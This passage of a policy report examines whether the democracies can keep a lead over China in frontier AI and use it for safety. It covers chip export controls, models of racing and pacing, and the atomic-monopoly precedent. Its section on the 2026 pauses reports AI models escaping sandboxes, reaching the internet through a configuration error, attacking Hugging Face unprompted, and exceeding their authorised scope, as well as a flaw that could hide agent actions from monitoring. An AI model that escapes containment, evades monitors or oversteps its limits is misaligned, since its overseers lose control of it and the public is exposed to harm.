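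Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but can't easily put it ahead, because the copy mostly gains abilities the original already has. It also forces the leader to choose between keeping its lead and making money from it, because any customer could copy the model. A company that keeps the model to itself avoids that risk but has no customers for it.

Research budgets affect the lead more slowly. In March 2026, The Strategist reported on an analysis that used data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The analysis projected that China would overtake the United States in public spending on research and development by 2028. The Strategist itself expects this to happen sooner because of recent American cuts, though the think tank that publishes it has long argued for more research spending.

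The projection leaves out spending by companies, which pay for most research and development in both countries, including nearly all the work on frontier AI. It also compares China with the United States alone, so spending by European governments, Japan and South Korea would add to the democracies' total. The projection matters most for basic research in universities, where companies spend little and results may take 20 years to reach industry.

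### Is the lead in invention the right one to keep?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments worry too much about who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread new general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, most widely through their economies.

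In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of science and dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding attributes this to its wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American industry used computers more widely, partly because American universities trained far more software engineers.

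Ding's argument draws on only three industrial revolutions, and each has other possible explanations (Japan also had a financial crash). But the argument fits the Soviet Union well. The country had many scientists and good programming research, but did worst at getting computers into use.

Ding has also argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", since it scores much better on innovation than on how well technology spreads through its economy. That would be encouraging for the democracies. But Anthropic and Chhabra fear that China could adopt slightly weaker AI faster. Chhabra cites China's manufacturing and defence industry, which he puts at more than twice the size of America's. China's rapid installation of industrial robots supports their view in manufacturing, and most of Ding's evidence predates the current AI models.

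Ding is explaining economic growth over several decades, whereas Drexler feared a machine that could decide a conflict soon after somebody built it. Such a machine would be dangerous even before it spread through a country's economy. AI seems to fit both cases. A model that can break into most computer networks is closer to Drexler's, and one that makes office work 20% faster is closer to Ding's. A lead in frontier models could therefore protect the democracies from a sudden danger and still leave them poorer than a rival that used AI better.

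### CoCom

The democracies have tried before to preserve a technological lead by controlling exports. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later from China. Japan joined soon afterwards. CoCom had no treaty and worked from a small office in Paris. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for an important item.

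CoCom stopped a lot of legal trade in computers, chips and machine tools, but it had serious leaks. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union large computer-guided milling machines, and a Norwegian state company supplied the controllers. American officials said that Soviet shipyards used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. It is uncertain how much difference this made, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

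It is even harder to say how many years CoCom added to the Western lead. The Soviet Union always lagged badly in computing, but the planned economy and the decision to copy IBM would have held it back even without controls. The controls probably made catching up more expensive and Soviet copies later and fewer. Another National Academy panel estimated in 1987 that American national-security controls had also cost the United States about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone.

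CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has Russia as a member and gives nobody a veto over another country's sales.

CoCom had two advantages that the democracies lack today. The Soviet bloc bought little Western technology anyway, so Western companies lost few customers. Soviet industry was also bad at turning a sample into a mass-produced product, which Chinese industry does very well.

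### Chip controls since 2022

The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, as it had already done with some other Chinese companies. It also persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to the whole country.

Under the rules, companies needed a licence, which they would rarely get, to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including chips made abroad with American technology. They also needed one to sell equipment to Chinese factories making advanced chips. American citizens and residents needed permission to help those factories, and some engineers left their jobs within days. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the other essential equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023.

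The first version covered only chips that were both very fast and very good at exchanging data with other chips, so NVIDIA sold China the A800 and H800, which were similar to its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, the basis of the R1 model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s, which NVIDIA could have sold it legally. The Commerce Department closed the loophole after a year by restricting chips based on processing power alone. Policy has changed direction several times since.

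| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Country-wide controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits catch the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, and on about 140 more companies | Tighter |
| April 2025 | NVIDIA needs a licence for the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China | Tighter |
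| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | The government will consider sales of the H200, in return for 25% | Looser |
| By November 2026 | New limits on Chinese firms renting chips abroad | Tighter |

The decision to allow H200 sales to China was the largest step back, since the chip is about six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump announced it on 8 December 2025, six days after Chhabra had urged senators to resist such sales. The January rule limited sales to half the number of chips that NVIDIA sold to American customers. Chinese customs officials then held up many of the chips, though their government approved some purchases.

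Two of the main gaps were smuggling and rental. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. That was legal when Anthropic wrote in May 2026, because the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

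### Evidence that the controls slow China

Some executives at Chinese technology companies have said that the controls on advanced chips work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or to get more help from Beijing, but they also have a reason to play it down, because their government would prefer them to say that the controls had failed.

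Chhabra told the Senate that the best American AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably had about a hundred times as many made. China is well ahead in electricity, having added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. It can therefore run less efficient chips, but it still has to make or buy enough of them.

The effect on models is harder to see, since Chinese laboratories have stayed within several months of American ones for years. This is partly because Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each rule took effect, and the first rules left the H800 on sale. Distillation has probably hidden some of the effect too. The larger lag and the delayed Chinese releases of autumn 2026 are what one would expect if the chip shortage had begun to slow Chinese laboratories, but the evidence covers only a few months.

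A simple model shows roughly how long a lead a compute advantage gives. If the leader has *k* times as much compute as the follower, and useful computing at the frontier, counting both more chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches today's frontier after ln *k* / ln *g* years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of 13 months, which corresponds to a *g* of about 13.

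With the same growth rate, doubling the advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would add only about three months, and a 24-month lead would require an advantage of roughly 170-fold. In the study that Anthropic cites, the projected advantage is 11-fold if the United States tightens its controls. That gives a lead of about 11 months, just short of Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, and it assumes that distillation stops completely. This calculation is crude, and Anthropic would object that it leaves out compounding. A leader with more compute can run more experiments and use its own AI models to do research, so its algorithms should improve faster than the follower's. Without substantial compounding, though, chip controls alone look unlikely to produce a two-year lead.

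### Evidence that they speed up self-sufficiency

Before the controls, Chinese companies mostly preferred foreign chips and equipment because they were better. The controls gave them a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, who then gained the money and practice they had lacked. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which had no EUV machines and used older ones. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had dropped from 95% to 50% in about four years. He called the controls a failure, though NVIDIA has a financial interest in selling to China.

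In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Many experts had expected China to need much longer.

The controls also take money from the companies that provide the lead. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value after the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. They found no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries. NVIDIA has grown enormously despite the controls, so the loss matters more for chip-equipment makers, which used to earn much of their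 revenue in China.

Anthropic replies that China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips. China's main investment fund for chips dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan from 2015, well before the country-wide controls. Chhabra adds that Beijing won't allow itself to become dependent on American chips, so selling it more would only fill a temporary gap. Since 2025, Beijing has discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell, which supports him. But this also shows that relaxing the controls didn't undo their effect, because Chinese leaders who have been cut off once have good reason to expect it to happen again.

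Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different periods. The controls limit how many chips China has this year and next, while the Chinese factories and machines they encourage will mostly arrive around 2030 or later. Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough to transform the world by 2028. If so, it makes sense to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a larger lead now. If the decisive period comes ten years later, the democracies may have used up their best means of slowing China before they needed it, and made China a stronger competitor.

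## How could a lead be turned into safety?

A country or company that leads in a dangerous technology can slow down and take more care. It can build defences before its rivals have anything to attack with. It can also use its position to set rules that others have to follow. Drexler wanted the democracies to be careful while they built their defences, and Amodei and Anthropic hope for all three. But a lead long enough for one of these may be far too short for another.

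### How much time a lead buys

This report's own simple calculation shows how much time a leader gains for safety by slowing down. Suppose the leader is L months ahead in working capability, measured in months of its own normal progress. If it slows to a fraction r of its normal pace while the follower moves at a faster pace q, the gap shrinks by q − r months every month, and the follower catches up after L/(q − r) months. The leader makes only r times its normal progress in that time, so it gains L(1 − r)/(q − r) months to spend on safety.

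This is how it works out for a lead of six months, which is near the lower end of current estimates for AI models:

| Follower's pace (q) | Leader's pace (r) | Months until they draw level | Months gained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 4.3 |

If the follower keeps up the leader's normal pace, a six-month lead gives the leader six months for safety work, no matter how much it slows down. Slowing slightly only spreads those months over a longer period. Slowing slightly gives more time for safety work if the follower is slower than the leader's normal pace, and stopping completely gives more if the follower is faster. Chip controls could therefore help in two ways, by lengthening the lead and by slowing the follower while the leader uses that lead. A leader that wants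 to stay ahead can use only part of its lead.

The gain is larger if the follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader, because it then slows down when the leader does. Let c be the share of its progress that comes from copying, and suppose it would otherwise match the leader's normal pace. Its pace is then cr + (1 − c), and the gain becomes L/(1 − c). If half of China's progress came from copying American models, a six-month lead would give a gain of 12 months. If three-quarters did, the gain would be 24 months.

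In *America First*, the blogger mtslive makes a similar point without the algebra, suggesting that coordination among American laboratories might be enough to slow the frontier and still preserve their lead. mtslive admits that this is speculation and asks for someone to measure how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Nobody seems to have a good figure. The formula is also a little optimistic, because a follower six months behind can keep copying the leader's existing work for six months before the slowdown affects it.

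### Does a lead make anyone more careful?

The arithmetic assumes that the leader wants to slow down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled whether it would.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

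If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. This is the highest safety level it can choose without tempting the runner-up to cut corners and overtake it. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level, until it reaches the maximum. This is the closest thing in the literature to a formula for Drexler's "comfortable" lead.

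The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. These figures come from setting μ = 2 in the paper's formulas. They show the direction of each effect and aren't forecasts.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

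Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk almost in half, and adding three more teams raises it a lot. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that discovers a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety than one that knows nothing about its position. If that is right, the regular public measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models may do some harm.

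Later work only partly supports this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. According to Emery-Xu's summary, races are safer when all states can see each other's capabilities than when each sees only its own, except in those very decisive races. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less. The two papers are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the best score always wins.

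Their model assumes that only the winner's AI, never the follower's, can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, partly by luck, and each can deploy it now or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

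A lead's effect on safety depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to win even by taking risks, the follower waits and the lead makes the race safer. If they are very hostile and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, the follower may deploy early because waiting probably means losing. In that case, the race would be safer if the follower caught up, since it could then get the same performance at less risk.

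This is a problem for the argument that a lead can be turned into safety, because a strong follower several months behind could be in the dangerous range. Whether China is in that range depends on how bad its leaders think losing would be, which outsiders can't measure, and on whether a weaker AI system could win anything decisive. If it couldn't, a gamble would be pointless and the lead would be safer than a tie. The effect of enmity is clearer, since more of it never makes the race safer in either model.

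*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research done during the lead can increase the total risk. A state that has held back its most powerful system because it is unreliable may deploy it once researchers have made it somewhat more reliable. A small improvement in safety is therefore not always worth having, at least while states are still holding such systems back.

### Amodei's plan for the extra time

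In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its own AI systems safe. He preferred to widen the lead with export controls rather than by speeding up American development, which would leave less time for care. He warned that the plan "may be futile".

In his example, the United States would still be 18 months ahead if China kept up America's normal pace. But recent measurements suggest a lead of six to nine months, and spending six months would use up most or all of it.

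In that interview, Amodei didn't think the evidence of danger was strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause. By September 2026 he wanted at least the American companies to slow down, and gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in July a swarm of agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to, while OpenAI was testing them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

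Amodei's pacing plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He says the steps needn't happen strictly in order, and Anthropic committed to outside evaluation straight away.

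NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a proposal for how companies should use the wait. They should fix weaknesses in how they run and contain models, work on alignment (making models do what their developers intend), study what happens inside models, and improve testing, since powerful models may behave differently when they are being assessed. Its proponent prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A model that reached a set level of capability could go no further until its developer had shown that it was safe in specified ways.

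Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument for saving a lead until models are worth studying. The risk is that the leader waits too long to slow down, or loses its lead before it does.

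Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. The current lead is too short to allow that much delay unless China also slows down, whether by agreement, for lack of chips or because it has less to copy. He says coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice America's lead, but coordination among American companies alone can't guarantee that the lead would last.

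On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training or release if a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, though it could use the model for safety work immediately.

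Two 90-day waits would add up to about six months, or roughly the whole American lead. Companies would actually lose less time than that, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. But the loss would grow as companies relied more on their newest models for research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait would matter most.

Even a purely American slowdown faces legal obstacles. The four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Within days, a lawsuit accused them of breaking competition law by coordinating (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Companies want an exemption for safety talks, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse. Congress had passed no new law by early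 December (Ya Libnan, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly for days or weeks.

| Company and month | What it held back | Length | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Over |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks | Probably over |
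| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | Still shelved when last reported |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | In force |

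Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, gives the dates. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again.

OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from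 monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations it had patched its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

A pause of less than two weeks can help when there are specific flaws to fix. It is much less likely to answer a research question, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

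Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a finished model protects the public from that model, but it doesn't by itself slow research inside the company.

Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company says no incident caused it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on its successor. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others will follow. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. The company announced the delay 11 days after raising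 $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever, so it had a lot of money at stake but also a new reason to look responsible.

Although six weeks is a small part of the American lead, it is a large part of Anthropic's lead over other American companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. When one company stops and the others don't, American AI keeps advancing almost as fast. The company that stopped may build a safer model, but everyone else gets little extra time before the most capable systems arrive.

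### Building defences first

Drexler expected the leader to use its lead to build working shields. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues make a similar case for AI today in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), urging the United States and its allies to secure an advantage in frontier AI and defend themselves together. Under their plan, the leader would use its models to discover dangers first and prepare for them before anyone hostile could exploit them.

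For this to work, the leader has to find the weakness, fix it and get the fix to everyone who needs it before followers gain the same ability. In hacking, Chinese models trail by about four to seven months. AI can now find weaknesses quickly, but fixing them and distributing the fixes often take longer than this lead.

OpenAI's agents, for example, found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, without realising that it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version then, so users remained exposed for months. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has already turned published browser fixes into working attacks.

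Anthropic disclosed a harder case on 30 November: its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. According to Ya Libnan, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. If someone improved the attack, a few months' warning would help but would be far too short, because the American government had planned to take until about 2035 to move its systems to those standards.

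Testing causes a similar delay in biology. In 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials. Faster design would barely have shortened the wait. Drexler's hope that automated engineers could do a million years' work in one year applies only to the work done on a computer.

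Defence works best when the leader can install it without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic, for example, says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Protecting every hospital and water company depends on many other organisations, so a lead of several months gives defenders a head start at best. The tools are also less purely defensive than Drexler's active shields, because a model that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

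### Setting rules: the case of DNA orders

Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Biotechnology already has such a rule. Many companies make DNA to order, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might try to buy the pieces from them. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is.

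The main voluntary group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, started in 2009, when Western firms were well ahead. Its members say they account for about 80% of the market. They include China's GenScript, so the early leaders' rule spread to a Chinese competitor without a treaty.

Whether 80% is enough depends on how many companies a buyer tries and whether the buyer knows which ones screen. Suppose screening never misses and each order has an 80% chance of going to a company that screens. A buyer who picks companies at random succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and about 67% of the time with five (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). To keep the chance of success over five attempts below 10%, companies that screen would need about 98% of the market. A buyer who knows which companies don't screen can order directly from one of them.

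Sharing information about refused orders would help a great deal. If the first refusal led straight to an investigation, the buyer would get only one attempt, and 80% coverage with sharing would work slightly better than 95% coverage without it. Small suppliers also matter out of proportion to their sales, because a firm with 1% of the market can still sell to the one dangerous buyer.

In practice, screening misses things. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers in 2023, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. The team had worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, which is a fair example of a leader using its head start for defence. The improved software still missed about 3% of the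 redesigned proteins most likely to work.

The United States could enforce this rule mainly as a large customer. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, though in May 2025 it ordered a revision of the policy. Such a policy gives foreign suppliers that want American business a reason to screen, but it doesn't affect those that sell only in their own countries. The technological lead matters more for desktop DNA printers, because their makers could build screening in, but Chinese and Western firms are now nearly equal in DNA synthesis.

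A rule for AI models would be harder to enforce, because one developer who ignores it can supply everyone. An open-weight model is easy to copy, and users can remove its safeguards. A rule that binds only American companies therefore keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only until a developer elsewhere releases a model that has it. The Toda Peace Institute, in *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance can't be limited to one coalition. It wants a United Nations process on verification, and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

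Amodei includes global coordination in his plan, but doubts it can achieve much. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that treaties might make things 10% safer, and that this 10% would be worth taking.

A leader could also offer to share technology in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest, so no one has to enforce it. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range. This gives the leader a reason to negotiate while it still has something to offer.

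### What if nobody can control the system?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark mainly objects that the strategy assumes the winner will control what it builds. He thinks developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work) than to knowing how to control it. If so, it hardly matters which country builds it first, because the machines would end up in charge. He would rather have governments set safety standards and let companies build powerful tools that people can control.

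Supporters of a lead can reply that it gives the leader time to solve the problem, but that answers Tegmark only if the lead lasts longer than the research takes. A leader that is six months ahead but needs five years of research will have to choose between being overtaken and building something it can't control. Nobody knows how long the research will take. If it takes many years, an agreement that stops everyone is much more useful than a lead.

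Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully people train models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi accepts that good practice deals with most problems in today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for much more powerful ones.

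Some leading developers now partly agree with Tegmark. In a memo published the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. They proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. A lead could give its holder more influence over where to set such limits, but the limits won't work if other developers ignore them.

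### What if the leader just goes faster?

A leader can also use its lead to get further ahead rather than to improve safety. Companies sell more when their models are better, and governments want the military advantage. In an essay against safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. On that view, no lead is large enough to justify slowing down for safety. In 2023, when American models were already ahead, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but the leading companies carried on.

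Anthropic's answer has been a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier and shows that careful practices can also win customers and staff. thezvi points out that this also means racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. Companies did give up some time, and Anthropic did so without being forced to by an accident of its own. But OpenAI stopped only after its models had escaped, and it started again within weeks.

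A better argument for speed is that if AI is starting to do AI research, a leader that hurries now may have a bigger lead to use for safety later, when the models are more dangerous and more worth studying. But the same reasoning will still apply next year and the year after, so the leader may never slow down. A checkpoint fixed in advance would commit it to stopping at a certain level of capability, even if the reasons for continuing looked good when it got there.

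## Have leading states used a lead for safety before?

In at least four cases, the United States government or American scientists tried to make a dangerous technology safer while the country led in it. They offered to put atomic energy under international control, gave up biological weapons, restricted their own genetic engineering and offered to share missile defences. Only the restrictions on genetic engineering, which had the least to do with military power, worked more or less as intended.

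### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the United States was the only country with a working bomb for just over four years. Nobody knew in advance how long this would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientific advisers, had guessed three or four. A CIA memo written three weeks after the Soviet test still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

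The American monopoly on atomic bombs was also less useful than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 by mid-1948, and specialists had to assemble each one before an aircraft could carry it.

In January 1946 the Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how to put atomic energy under international control. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who wrote most of the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They didn't trust inspection alone, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Countries could keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors. A country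 running its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the mine was for.

The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A country could still seize the plants on its own territory, but other countries would have some warning and would have plants on theirs. The United States would hand over its knowledge and give up its bombs in stages, but the report didn't set a timetable.

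President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, Baruch made one major change: he added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The original plan had deliberately omitted enforcement to avoid suggesting that the Soviet Union couldn't be trusted. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946.

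Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

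The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations in 1946, so it had reason to think that, without a veto, the United States would control any punishment. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a news report in which Gromyko called it "light-minded" of Baruch to suggest that only would-be violators wanted a veto. Gromyko did accept that inspection bodies should have a role.

Other American actions that summer made the offer less convincing. In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

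Stalin might have rejected a better offer too. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped it. Baruch's proposed penalties gave him an easy reason to refuse, but they probably weren't his main reason.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspection of declared plants, which the Americans thought far too weak, and the talks gradually ended.

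In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given the Soviets the design, which probably saved them a year or two. Truman responded to the test in January 1950 by ordering work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

Some people wanted to use the US atomic monopoly much more aggressively while it lasted. Early in 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The head of the Air War College, General Orvil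 Anderson, then told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

The administration disowned Matthews, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and many officials shared his moral objection. They also had practical reasons to hold back. A 1949 military study estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30–40%, but wouldn't make its government surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. American planners didn't know where all the Soviet bomb plants were. Before the test, anyone who believed the longer forecasts thought there were years left to decide.

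### Giving up biological weapons

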